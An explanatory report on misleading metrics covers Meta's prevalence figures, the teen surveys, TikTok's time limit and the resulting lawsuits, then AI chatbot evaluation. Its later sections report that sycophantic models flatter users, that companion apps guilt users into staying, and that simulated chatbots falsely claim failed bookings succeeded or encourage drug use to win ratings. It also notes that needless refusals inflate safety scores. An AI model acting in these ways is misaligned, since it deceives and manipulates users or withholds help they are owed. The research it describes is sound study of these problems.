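A company could generally still record a sale if a repo ended on the same day that the securities matured. FASB closed this gap in a 2014 update that required companies to record these deals as secured borrowings too, as Smeaton explains. The update also required companies to disclose more about their repos, according to EisnerAmper's *New ASU 2014-11 Disclosures for Year End 2015* (2016).

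## How Meta and TikTok measured harm to teenagers

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, measures harm using its own definitions, whereas an accounting board wrote the definition that excluded Lehman's loans. Meta sets the rules for what people may post, then publishes an estimate of how often users see posts that break them. In 2021, it estimated that posts breaking its bullying rules made up about 0.05% of views on Instagram. In a survey Meta ran the same year, about one in eight Instagram users aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted sexual advances in the past week. Several US states later accused Meta of publishing reassuring numbers while withholding alarming ones. According to another state's lawsuit, TikTok judged a time limit for teenagers by the press coverage it brought.

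### How Meta calculates prevalence

Meta's regular Community Standards Enforcement Reports feature a metric called *prevalence*, the estimated share of content views that are views of rule-breaking content. Meta takes a random sample of views, and reviewers check whether the content in each one breaks a particular rule:

prevalence = sampled views of rule-breaking content ÷ all sampled views

Meta estimated the prevalence of bullying and harassment on Instagram at 0.05% to 0.06% for the third quarter of 2021, or five to six views in every 10,000.

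Prevalence is a sensible measure of how well a platform enforces its rules. The number of posts that moderators remove is harder to interpret because it rises both when moderators work harder and when users behave worse. Prevalence also includes rule-breaking posts that nobody reported, and it gives more weight to posts that more people saw.

But if a post breaks no rule, the reviewer counts it as a clean view, whatever it did to the person who saw it. Arturo Béjar, an engineer who led Facebook's work on user safety until 2015, told a US Senate subcommittee in *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar* (2023) that well over 90% of the problems people reported in those years did not technically violate company policy. In half of the experiences that teenagers rated as most intense, the content looked benign to outside observers. For instance, a photo of a party can be painful for the one classmate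 who wasn't invited.

Blind recoding would not find these harms, because a stranger would approve the party photo, as Meta's reviewer did. An investigator has to ask the people affected, as with the fake accounts at Wells Fargo.

The sample also excludes private messages, so the prevalence figure doesn't change when an adult asks a 14-year-old for nude photos in one, even though the request breaks Meta's rules. Béjar said that as late as September 2023, neither he nor the teenagers he knew could find a way to flag an Instagram conversation for unwanted sexual advances.

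User reports would not have filled the gap. In October 2021, Béjar emailed Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and other senior leaders with figures on what happened after a bad experience on Instagram. Each week, 51% of surveyed users had one. Of those, 1% reported the content, and 2% of the people who reported it got it taken down. For every million users, that gives:

1,000,000 × 51% × 1% × 2% ≈ 100 people

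About 510,000 people had a bad experience, and about 100 of them got the content removed. Many of the other experiences were probably minor, or involved content that Meta had no good reason to remove. Even so, a company that relied on reports and removals would know very little about what its users went through.

### The survey of bad experiences

Béjar returned to the company in 2019 as a consultant to Instagram's well-being team, which surveyed users directly. The Record's *Meta whistleblower testimony adds fuel to push for online kids safety bill* reports that the team called its survey BEEF, short for "Bad Emotional Experience Feedback", and sampled about 238,000 users. *Uploaded and Re-Uploaded*, an investigation by the Japanese newsroom Tansa, reports 270,000 responses. Either sample is large enough that chance would barely affect the results.

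The survey asked people whether, in the previous seven days on Instagram, they had received unwanted sexual advances, been bullied, seen hostility toward someone because of race or religion, or felt worse about themselves after looking at other people's posts. The table gives the results for 13- to 15-year-olds. The early figures come from Béjar's email, and the later ones from his testimony, Tansa and *His Job Was to Make Instagram Safe for Teens* (2023), a news article about him.

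| Experience in the past seven days | Early figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Received unwanted sexual advances | 24.4% | 13% |
| Were bullied | 21.8% | 11% |
| Felt worse about themselves after seeing others' posts | 39.4% | more than 20% |
| Saw hostility based on race, religion or identity | not given | 26% |

In a 2021 company survey, probably the same one, more than 8% of this age group also said they had seen someone harm themselves or threaten to do so on Instagram. Tech Oversight (2025), a campaign group, takes that figure from a court filing by people suing Meta.

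Meta's research team revised the rate of unwanted advances from 24.4% to 13%. This was probably an honest correction, because Béjar, who had every reason to object to an unfair revision, uses the lower figure himself and calls it "still a shocking number". The rows on bullying and self-image call for more caution, since Béjar does not describe those revisions and the early and later figures may not come from identical questions.

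Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that the survey covered users worldwide and did not precisely define unwanted advances. The missing definition is a fair criticism, because one 14-year-old may count a clumsy compliment from a classmate while another counts only messages from adults. People also tend to remember memorable events as more recent than they were, so some of the advances probably happened more than a week earlier. The worldwide sample matters less, because Meta's prevalence figures are also worldwide. Even if the true rate were half what the survey found, about one in 15 young teenagers would have received an unwanted sexual advance each week.

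### Why 0.05% and 13% cannot be compared

The 13% and 0.05% figures aren't directly comparable, mainly because the first is a share of people and the second is a share of views. They also cover different harms and age groups. Dividing one by the other therefore doesn't show that Meta understated the harm by a factor of 260.

Suppose that a teenager sees 200 posts a day, or 1,400 a week, and that each has a 0.05% chance of being a bullying post. Then:

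chance of seeing at least one in a week = 1 − 0.9995^1,400 ≈ 50%

A prevalence of 0.05% could mean that half of all users see a bullying post every week or that almost nobody does, and Meta would publish the same figure in both cases. A thousand teenagers who each view 200 posts a day have 1.4 million views a week between them, of which 700 are of bullying posts. If all 700 go to the same ten teenagers, only 1% of the group sees any bullying, and those ten see it ten times a day.

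Meta could settle the matter by sampling people instead of views and checking everything each person saw in a week. For just a thousand teenagers, reviewers would have to check 1.4 million views, which would cost much more than asking the teenagers and would still miss the party photo.

Prevalence and BEEF can therefore both be accurate, and Meta is right that they don't contradict each other. But a parent wants to know how likely something bad is to happen to their child, and 0.05% looks like an answer to that question. Béjar objected to this use of the number. He testified that when reports of harm came out, Meta would respond by talking about prevalence, and that there was a large gap between its "narrow definition of prevalence" and what users experienced.

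Béjar also said that once Meta has a metric, employees have incentives to improve it, and the metric helps determine how many people work in a department. For Meta, he said, "a problem that is not measured is a problem that doesn't exist". According to *His Job Was to Make Instagram Safe for Teens*, managers who had built careers on small improvements in prevalence did not welcome the suggestion that the approach wasn't working. Stone called it "absurd" to suggest that the surveys conflicted with prevalence and said that Meta acted on both.

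### How the states used the gap

In October 2023 Utah sued Meta, alleging that the company "routinely published misleading reports" showing impressively low rates of harmful experiences while it concealed other data (Utah Division of Consumer Protection, 2023). Tennessee's complaint similarly alleges that Meta used low prevalence figures to create a "façade" of safety, and that it limited internal access to alarming findings so that they would not leak to parents and lawmakers.

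Both allegations could hold even if every published figure is true. The states argue that a true number can mislead people if the company knows something worse and withholds it, much as Valukas argued about Lehman's accounts. This argument is stronger where Meta used prevalence to describe what it is like to be on Instagram than where it used prevalence only to describe how well it enforced its rules.

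A group of 29 states also sued Meta in federal court in 2023. Four of them, California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey, went to trial in Oakland in August 2026. Béjar testified there that Meta's internal studies showed young users had harmful experiences at much higher rates than the company acknowledged, according to OPB's *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement* (2026). The case settled in the trial's second week, so the jury never decided whether publishing prevalence figures without the survey results had deceived anyone.

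### "Problematic use" and addiction

The states and many families also accused Meta of designing its apps to be addictive, but the company prefers the term "problematic use". Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified in a separate trial in Los Angeles on February 11, 2026 that he did not believe people could be clinically addicted to social media. Huamani and Ortutay (2026), in *Instagram chief grilled over his previous use of 'addiction' to describe smartphones*, report that he distinguished clinical addiction from problematic use, which he said he and his colleagues used to mean "someone spending more time on Instagram than they feel good about".

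The plaintiff's lawyer then quoted a podcast interview from a few years earlier, in which Mosseri had called social media use an "addiction". Mosseri replied that he had probably used the word "too casually", and that he was now careful with it because someone very close to him had experienced serious clinical addiction. His explanation is believable, and people do say they are addicted to chocolate, but he was also testifying in a case that depended on whether Instagram was addictive.

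The milder phrase resembles "pseudoaddiction" in opioid marketing, but Meta has a better defense than the opioid companies had. Opioids are known to cause addiction, while clinicians still dispute whether social media does. DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's manual, recognizes gambling as an addictive disorder and lists internet gaming as a condition that needs more research, but has no diagnosis for social media. The World Health Organization's classification of diseases includes gaming disorder, which involves losing control over play, putting it ahead of other activities and continuing despite harm, but has no equivalent for social media.

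Anna Lembke, a Stanford psychiatrist who treats addiction, is among the clinicians who think social media can be addictive in much the way drugs are. Skeptics worry that this view treats ordinary habits as illnesses. In 2020 Satchell and colleagues made this point by rewriting the kind of questions researchers use to measure social media addiction to ask about spending time with friends in person. By the usual scoring, 69% of participants were addicted to their friends. This is a good reason to distrust high estimates from such questionnaires, but it does not rule out that some people lose control of their scrolling.

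Meta's definition of problematic use depends on how users feel about the time they spend, so even someone who rejects the word "addiction" can object to it. The definition excludes a 13-year-old who happily scrolls until three every morning but includes an adult who regrets twenty minutes. Other researchers use the same phrase for something much closer to addiction. When the World Health Organization's European office reported in 2024 that 11% of adolescents showed signs of problematic social media use, it meant symptoms such as being unable to control their use and neglecting other activities. This is a jingle, one term used for two different things, and a reader who knew only one of the definitions would misunderstand any figure based on the other.

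Facebook's researchers had published another definition in 2019. They counted people who reported both a lack of control over their use and a serious effect on their sleep, relationships, work or studies, and estimated that at most 3.1% of US users qualified. In a 2025 court filing, lawyers suing Meta alleged that the same survey had put another 55% of users in a milder category that the published paper left out. If so, the stricter threshold reduced the share of users counted as having a problem from 58% to about 3%. That threshold may well be better, since "mild" problems with an app can be trivial, but readers could have judged that for themselves if they had seen both numbers.

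### TikTok's 60-minute prompt

In March 2023 TikTok announced a default daily limit of 60 minutes for users under 18. The limit was weak because a teenager who reached it could enter a passcode and keep watching. Most of what outsiders know about how TikTok judged the tool comes from a lawsuit that Kentucky's attorney general filed in October 2024. The state redacted parts of its complaint so poorly that reporters from Kentucky Public Radio and NPR could read them. The account that follows is the state's allegation, based on quotations from TikTok's internal documents.

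According to the complaint, TikTok measured the tool's success by whether it improved public trust in the platform through media coverage. One project manager wrote, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent." This measure substituted one goal for another, as the heater company did when it asked customers whether they found its safety switch reassuring.

TikTok did measure time spent as well. In its tests, teenagers' average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to about 107, a drop of 1.4%. TikTok had also planned to revisit the design if teenagers' use fell by more than 10%:

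108.5 minutes − 10% ≈ 98 minutes

So if a tool advertised as a 60-minute limit had brought average use below 98 minutes, TikTok would have treated that as a reason to reconsider it. The complaint alleges that the company released the tool despite seeing how little it reduced use.

In TikTok's defense, companies routinely set thresholds like this when they test a change, so that someone checks whether a large effect is a mistake, and revisiting a design doesn't necessarily mean weakening it. The average may also understate the effect on heavy users, since it probably includes teenagers who watched for less than an hour and never saw the prompt. TikTok said the complaint took quotations and outdated documents out of context. In the same statement, it cited default screen time limits among the safety features it had introduced voluntarily. It did introduce them voluntarily, but that doesn't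 show that they work.

Instagram had a similar feature, called "take a break", which prompts people to stop after scrolling for a while. George Volichenko, a former data scientist on Instagram's well-being team, testified in Oakland that the team wanted to turn it on automatically for younger teenagers, because people are far more likely to use a feature they would have to switch off. Managers refused. "The tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable," Volichenko said, referring to how long and how often people use Meta's products. *Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief's frustration over safety feature* (Ortutay, 2026) reports the testimony.

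Volichenko also said he had been told that his team existed mainly to protect the company in upcoming lawsuits. That is one employee's account, and Mosseri objected in court to the focus on one feature out of many. Meta has turned on "take a break" by default for teenagers since it introduced separate teen accounts in 2024. That will have raised the number of teenagers who get the prompt, but it doesn't show whether they now spend less time on Instagram.

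Béjar had run into the same difficulty at Facebook years earlier. His team built a tool for teenagers who were being bullied, and the share of 13- and 14-year-olds who completed its questions rose from 11% to 82%. This showed that they were willing to use the tool, but not that it helped them. Béjar testified that by 2015 the team had learned that the best measure was to ask, "Did you get help with what you needed?"

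### How the US cases ended

The Los Angeles case concerned one young woman, known in court as KGM, who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. TikTok and Snap settled with her before the trial. Ortutay reports that the remaining defendants, Meta and Google (which owns YouTube), were held liable for harms their platforms caused, and that KGM received $6 million in total. Her lawsuit was a test case for thousands of similar ones. The verdict rejected the companies' defense in her case, but it could not settle whether social media addiction is a medical disorder.

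New Mexico's case dealt more directly with what Meta told the public. A jury there ordered Meta to pay $375 million for violating the state's consumer protection laws, according to News From The States. Unlike the settlement in Oakland, the verdict is a finding against Meta, but we can't tell from the sum alone what the jury thought of the prevalence figures.

Four states were in the trial, but the Oakland settlement, announced on August 26, 2026, covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Texas made a separate deal worth more than $1 billion.

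Meta will pay the larger group at least $12.1 billion over ten years, and another $5 billion if other major social media companies agree to comparable protections for young people, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion*. Meta urged its rivals to join even though this would increase its payment, arguing in *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) that teenagers who run into limits on one app move to another. This is a reasonable point about safety, but it is also what a company would say if it didn't want to lose young users to TikTok.

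Under the proposed terms, teenagers would generally get two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined, and no access between midnight and 6 a.m. They couldn't turn off the daily limit, as they can TikTok's prompt, but many would use the apps too little to be affected by it. If TikTok adopted a two-hour limit, a teenager who used it for 107 minutes a day, the average in its own test, wouldn't reach it. The limit would mainly help the heaviest users, so an average across all teenagers would be a poor measure of its effect. It would also work only if Meta knows which users are teenagers. Within a year, Meta would have to be able to distinguish under-13, teenage and adult users and meet set standards of accuracy, according to Tech Policy Press' *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*.

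Two other settlement terms affect what Meta reports about itself. Meta must hire an independent auditor with "expansive access to information and resources", who may speak directly to the attorneys general. The settlement also bars Meta from "further false, misleading, or deceptive statements around its safety features", according to WNYC's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial*. The word "further" comes from the states' side and implies that earlier statements were false, which the Oakland jury never got to decide. It is unclear whether the ban would cover an accurate prevalence figure that misleads parents, since such a figure describes content and not a safety feature. The auditor's access may matter more, because an outsider who could see both the enforcement reports and the surveys could have compared them without Béjar.

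### The European proceedings

The European Commission is pursuing the same companies under the Digital Services Act, the EU law that requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. On February 6, 2026, it published preliminary findings that TikTok's addictive design broke that law. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the Commission objected to infinite scroll, which keeps "rewarding" users with new videos and can put them into "autopilot mode".

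The Commission also found TikTok's screen time tools too easy to dismiss to be effective. TikTok's own measure of success did not test whether the tools were effective. The company could face a fine of up to 6% of the worldwide turnover of its parent, ByteDance. ByteDance reportedly hoped for turnover of as much as $186 billion in 2025, which would put the maximum fine at about $11 billion. TikTok called the findings "categorically false" and promised to challenge them.

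Similar preliminary findings against Instagram and Facebook followed on July 10 (Euronews, *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features*, 2026). In *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA*, Stanciuc (2026) writes that Meta could be fined up to $12 billion if it does not disable autoplay and infinite scroll. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* concerns the "rabbit hole effect" of TikTok's recommendations. These findings are all preliminary, and the companies can respond before the Commission decides whether to impose a fine.

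## What "helpfulness", "satisfaction" and "retention" count in AI evaluation

Companies that build AI chatbots judge them partly by how people react. They record which of two answers a rater prefers, whether a user clicks a thumbs-up, and whether the user comes back, and they call the results "helpfulness", "satisfaction" and "retention". They can also use these numbers to train the chatbot, so if a harm raises the numbers, the model may learn to cause more of it. Meta's prevalence figures could mislead parents and regulators, but Meta did not use them to produce the posts they measured.

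### How ratings train a model

A large language model, the program behind a chatbot, first learns to predict text from a huge collection of writing. Developers then train it to behave like an assistant. In training on human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. The developer uses their choices to train a second model, called a preference model or reward model, to predict what people would pick, then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score highly with this second model. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) note in *Who's in Charge?* that developers now also use artificial training data, such as examples generated from written principles, but that human feedback is still central.

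The preference model gives each answer a score. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, a report on Meta's social chatbots, use a standard formula to connect the scores to people's choices:

probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If answer A scores one point more than answer B, the model predicts that 73% of raters would choose A. The scores depend only on which answers raters chose. If raters choose a wrong answer because it is worded confidently, the wrong answer gets the higher score.

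### What each word records

"Helpfulness" usually means that a rater preferred one answer to another, but datasets differ in who the raters are and what they are asked to do. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) compares three large collections of ratings. For Anthropic's HH-RLHF, paid workers chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves. On Chatbot Arena, real users vote on answers to their own questions. Community Alignment recruited raters in five countries to capture a range of values. Because the HH-RLHF workers only imagined needing advice, they could not find out whether it worked.

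"Satisfaction" is a survey score or a click. Among the signals they tried, Nie and colleagues took a thumbs-up to indicate a "helpful or accurate response" and a further message within ten minutes to indicate "engaging and satisfactory content". But users also send further messages to complain about mistakes. Clicks are also rare. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 0.1% of messages on the Meta AI chatbot received a heart.

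"Retention" is the share of users who come back. Han and colleagues count a user as retained if they are active between 8 and 14 days after their first day. *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), a paper on combining chatbots, acknowledges that retention "may not perfectly align" with what is of interest. It also measures the average time each visitor spends, but a user who can't stop chatting would raise both measures.

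| Word | What the company records | Harms that would raise the number |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Which of two answers a rater prefers | Flattery, errors stated with confidence |
| Satisfaction | Thumbs-ups, hearts or survey scores | Flattery, false beliefs the user doesn't notice |
| Retention | Whether the user is active again days later | Dependence, pressure not to leave |

Good answers also raise helpfulness, satisfaction and retention scores, which is why companies use them. When a harm raises these scores, the company counts that harm as success, as Wells Fargo did with unauthorized accounts.

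Evaluators can't learn much about what a satisfaction metric measures by checking it against retention. Han and colleagues chose hearts as their measure of satisfaction partly because users who gave more of them came back more often. When the share of hearts in a user's first-day feedback was ten percentage points higher, the odds of retention were 8% higher. That supports hearts as a measure of satisfaction only if people return because they are satisfied. A lonely user who had become dependent on the chatbot might also give hearts and return.

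### Flattering advice earns higher ratings

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The study also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, all from cases where the community had decided the poster did. The models sided with the poster 51% of the time. The models dated from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better or worse.

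Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four Reddit disputes and read an AI-written reply that either endorsed or criticized what they had done. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. Participants in all three experiments then rated how right they had been and how willing they were to apologize or otherwise make amends. The table shows how flattering replies changed the average ratings compared with critical ones.

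| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying the tone | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined dispute, varying the supposed author | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

Participants also rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the first and third experiments, they were 13% more inclined to use the same model again for similar questions. A company that compared the two chatbots by user ratings would have picked the one that made people less willing to apologize. Participants often called the flattering chatbot "objective" or "fair", which means many did not realize it was flattering them.

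The other chatbot was hardly neutral, which weakens the comparison. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in a preprint under the same title, report that it was told to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some of the difference may therefore have arisen because the harsh chatbot pushed people to apologize and annoyed them into giving low ratings. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version, and explain that people often took neutral replies as approval.

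It is also unclear how much harm the live chats did. Nobody had established who was at fault in the participants' own conflicts, and someone who did nothing wrong has no reason to apologize. The imagined disputes are better evidence of harm because a crowd had already judged them, but they put no real friendships at risk.

### Approval of conversations that distorted beliefs

Sharma and colleagues looked for similar harms in real use. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. They used an automated system to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations by whether the exchange could distort the user's beliefs about reality, replace the user's moral judgments, or take over personal decisions. In one pattern, Claude confirmed a user's theory of persecution. In another, it wrote complete romantic messages that the user apparently sent unchanged. The most common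 severe risk, distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations.

They then classified over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three types had a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. This was true across subjects, so the difference wasn't only due to people rating personal conversations more warmly than help with code.

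In a few conversations, the harm seemed to have happened already. When users had apparently adopted a false belief, approval was again above average. When they had acted on Claude's words or judgments in ways that didn't fit their own values, approval was well below average, and they often expressed regret. One cluster of users who had sent messages drafted by Claude said things like "it wasn't me". Ratings seem to reflect only the harms that users have noticed, as with Wells Fargo's customer surveys.

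Users chose whether to give these ratings, and each rating covers a whole conversation. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. The classifier also makes mistakes, and Sharma and colleagues warn against treating its rates as precise.

They also tested whether using a preference model to select answers would make Claude's answers reflect the users' apparent preference. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit answers that took over someone's judgment, generated 32 answers to each, and used a standard Anthropic preference model to select the best. Selecting more strongly for high scores barely changed the share of harmful answers. The model had been trained to reward honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, which may be why its scores did not favor harmful answers as the users apparently did. But its scores did not reliably penalize those answers either.

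### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Companion apps offer AI characters as friends or partners, and most make money from advertising, subscriptions or extras, so they profit when users stay. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six of these apps respond when a user says goodbye. In 200 conversations per app, a language model played the user, chatted briefly and said it was leaving. Two people then read the replies.

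Five of the apps tried to manipulate the user in reply to 374 of 1,000 goodbyes, or 37%. They suggested that the user was leaving too soon, claimed to be hurt, or hinted at something the user would miss. The rates ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a well-being app called Flourish, never did this. The paper's abstract applies the 37% to all 1,200 goodbyes and calls them "real", but the rate across all six apps is 31%, and the users were simulated.

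Two experiments tested whether these replies work on people. In one, 1,161 adults chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received either a neutral reply or a manipulative one. They could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In the other, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated, out of 100, how likely they would be to quit the app. The table gives the averages for four of the six replies.

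| Reply to the goodbye | Extra time | Extra messages | Intention to quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Curiosity ("before you go, I want to say one more thing") | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Guilt ("Please don't leave, I need you!") | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |
| Restraint ("No, you're not going") | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |

In a third experiment, with 1,160 people, the curiosity reply again kept people chatting longer than a neutral reply did, but they didn't expect to enjoy continuing any more than the neutral group, so enjoyment doesn't explain why they stayed. In 75% of 250 conversations where people kept typing after a manipulative reply, the person repeated that they wanted to leave. Some wrote back only to be polite, and others were annoyed ("weirdo...").

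Every one of these replies would count as a user continuing the conversation, and so as a sign of "satisfactory content", under the definition Nie and colleagues used for Meta's chatbots. De Freitas and colleagues did not test Meta's characters, so their results show a problem with the measure but are not evidence of how those characters behave.

None of the experiments measured retention itself, because nobody tracked whether people came back a week later. The intentions to quit suggest that guilt would eventually drive some users away. The curiosity reply kept people longest and gave them no more reason to quit, so a company that watched both time spent and retention would see nothing wrong with it.

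### Training on users' approval

In 2024, researchers could only simulate what would happen if a company trained a model directly on its users' clicks. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), one language model played users who rated another. A travel-booking chatbot learned to say that a failed booking had gone through, because the simulated users could not see the error and rated the chatbot higher. A therapy chatbot learned to encourage drug use in users who wanted that encouragement.

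The therapy chatbot learned this even when only 2% of the simulated users would reward it, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. An average across all users would barely show such a harm. If a model encouraged drug use in 90% of its conversations with 2% of users, the overall rate would be 0.90 × 0.02 = 1.8%. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, the model scored about the same after this training as before.

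Williams and colleagues also used another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The booking chatbot stopped lying about bookings, but it learned to talk users out of traveling. The experiment shows how training on misleading ratings affects a model, but it doesn't measure how often real people give such ratings, because the simulated users had instructions that made them easy to exploit.

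Han and colleagues have since trained chatbots on the reactions of real users. They built a model to predict which answers would get a heart, then trained three versions of Meta's chatbot, giving the model's score no weight, a small weight or a larger weight. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, hearts rose by 9.7% with the small weight and by 28% with the larger one. The chatbot's tone became "more positive and bubbly". A model trained with too much weight on hearts could end up repeating "Bye! Sending Love!", because people often give a heart as they finish a conversation.

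This is much milder than what Williams and colleagues saw, and Han and colleagues had kept separate scores for helpfulness and safety in the training. They write in their introduction that the chatbot gained up to 28% more hearts "while maintaining helpfulness and safety". But in their results both scores fell, and helpfulness fell further as the weight on hearts rose.

Training a model to sound friendlier may also make it less accurate. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that training for warmth raised the rate of wrong answers by about 7.6 percentage points, and by about 11 points when users had stated a belief. If users reward warmth, their approval could rise while the answers get worse.

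Other companies have aimed at return visits for years. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) reports that tuning the Chai app to keep conversations going made them up to 70% longer and raised retention by more than 30%. Chai later had the lowest rate of manipulative goodbyes among the five apps that used them, so aiming for engagement does not always produce that harm.

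Nie and colleagues describe a recent, much larger effort on the characters people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Seven of the eight models that Meta released between July 2024 and April 2025 increased engagement, by up to 19.4% on one measure. Nie and colleagues call their goal "engagement", which is more accurate than "satisfaction". Each test lasted seven days, long enough to see whether people chat more but too short to see whether they come to depend on the characters.

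### How much of the flattery comes from ratings

Two papers from late 2026 suggest that human ratings, which many researchers have blamed for sycophancy, are only part of the cause. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, working at Meta, used an AI grader to score how strongly each answer in the three collections of ratings agreed with the user. In HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 in Community Alignment. Some of this agreement was warranted because the user was right.

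The average hides a large difference in the cases that matter most. When users made a moral or personal claim that the grader judged invalid, Chatbot Arena's voters favored agreement by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's raters leaned against it by 2.3 points. One possible reason is that Chatbot Arena's voters rate answers to their own questions. Two companies could both report "helpfulness" but measure quite different things, depending on whom they asked.

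In *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), Yang, Zehr and colleagues ran three sycophancy tests on three small open models after each stage of training. Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were just after it, and at least 85% of their final scores. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choice of earlier training data is more to blame than users' tastes.

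This is good evidence against the simple explanation that models flatter because people preferred flattery. It is weaker evidence about training on live users' clicks, since the three models learned from fixed sets of paired answers. The ratings also remain a flawed measure, because users tend to like flattery. A company that relies on approval scores will have trouble noticing it, even if the model learned to flatter from its earliest training data.

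### Are users the best judges?

The obvious defense of these metrics is that adults know what is good for them and mostly return to it, so a company that overrides their ratings because it disapproves of what they like is paternalistic. Han and colleagues make part of this argument when they say that paid raters follow guidelines written by researchers, whose priorities may differ from those of ordinary users. Sharma and colleagues allow that the high approval they found may reflect a real wish to defer to someone else's judgment, as people do in many healthy relationships. They also warn that an AI model that replaced a user's values with its own, however kindly, would do the same kind of harm.

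The argument is strongest against Cheng and colleagues' live chats, because whether to apologize to a sister is the user's decision, and neither a Reddit forum nor a chatbot company has much standing to overrule it. The results on regret also support the argument, since users gave low ratings when they could see that something had gone wrong.

The argument that counting approval respects users' choices is much weaker when users didn't know what they were approving. Someone who gives a thumbs-up because the assistant falsely said a booking went through has not chosen to be lied to. The same goes for a user who has come to believe in a conspiracy because Claude confirmed it. Respecting people's choices usually means respecting informed ones, and a click can't show whether the user was informed.

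The goodbye experiments pose a different problem for the argument, because the people in them said what they wanted. Most of those who kept typing repeated that they were leaving. A company that counts their extra minutes as a preference overrides their stated wishes, which is what people who make this argument accuse their critics of doing.

We also can't assume that people leave once a product stops serving them. Guilt made people want to quit, as the defense predicts, but curiosity did not. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found that some people who notice a chatbot's flattery start using it only for practical tasks. Because they still open the app, a retention figure would count them the same as satisfied users. Another user in the same research described the opposite reaction: "Out of loneliness, you begin accepting it."

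A company can publish users' approval ratings next to an estimate of how often its model misleads people, without overriding anyone's choice of model. It could also ask users to rate the advice again a week later, when they know how it turned out, which relies on their judgment more than a single click does. The charge of paternalism is more serious when a company uses the harm estimate to change how the model answers, particularly on moral questions where its staff have no special expertise.

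### When a refusal counts as safe

If a safety score counts only harmful answers, a model can improve it by refusing to answer. Suppose that 1,000 people ask a chatbot whether they can take two common medicines together, and ten of them plan to misuse the answer. A model that answers everyone gives ten unsafe answers, for a safety score of 99%. A model that refuses everyone scores 100%, but it leaves the 990 people who meant no harm to guess, and some of them will guess wrong. This definition of "unsafe" covers what the model said but leaves out what happened to the people it turned away.

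Measures of sycophancy can have the same gap. Bhattacharjee and colleagues flag a model that agrees when it should have objected, but not one that strongly challenges a correct claim, although they consider that a mistake too. A model that contradicted everyone would therefore score perfectly on inappropriate agreement. In Sharma and colleagues' test of the preference model, a refusal could count as an answer that avoided taking over the user's judgment. That is fair if someone wants a verdict on their marriage, but less fair if they urgently need to know what to do. Sharma and colleagues say that for people in acute crisis, immediate safety should come before encouragement to work things out for themselves.

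A safety score can reward a model for refusing harmless requests. User approval does not reliably correct this, because users also dislike justified refusals, such as refusals to help with something dangerous. Han and colleagues found that their model for predicting heart reactions sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals. Filtering the training data barely helped, so they relied on the separate safety score instead.

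Nie and colleagues deal with this more directly by asking their raters whether each response is a "false refusal", where the model declined a request it should have fulfilled, so wrongly refused requests get their own category. The category still depends on who decides what the model should have done, and a company that wants longer conversations has a reason to call more refusals false. Outsiders could check the labels by recoding the refused requests blind.

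## How flattery passed as user approval in ChatGPT in 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered people. Users who had tried the new version before its release preferred it. Williams and colleagues had simulated this problem in 2024, before it reached the public.

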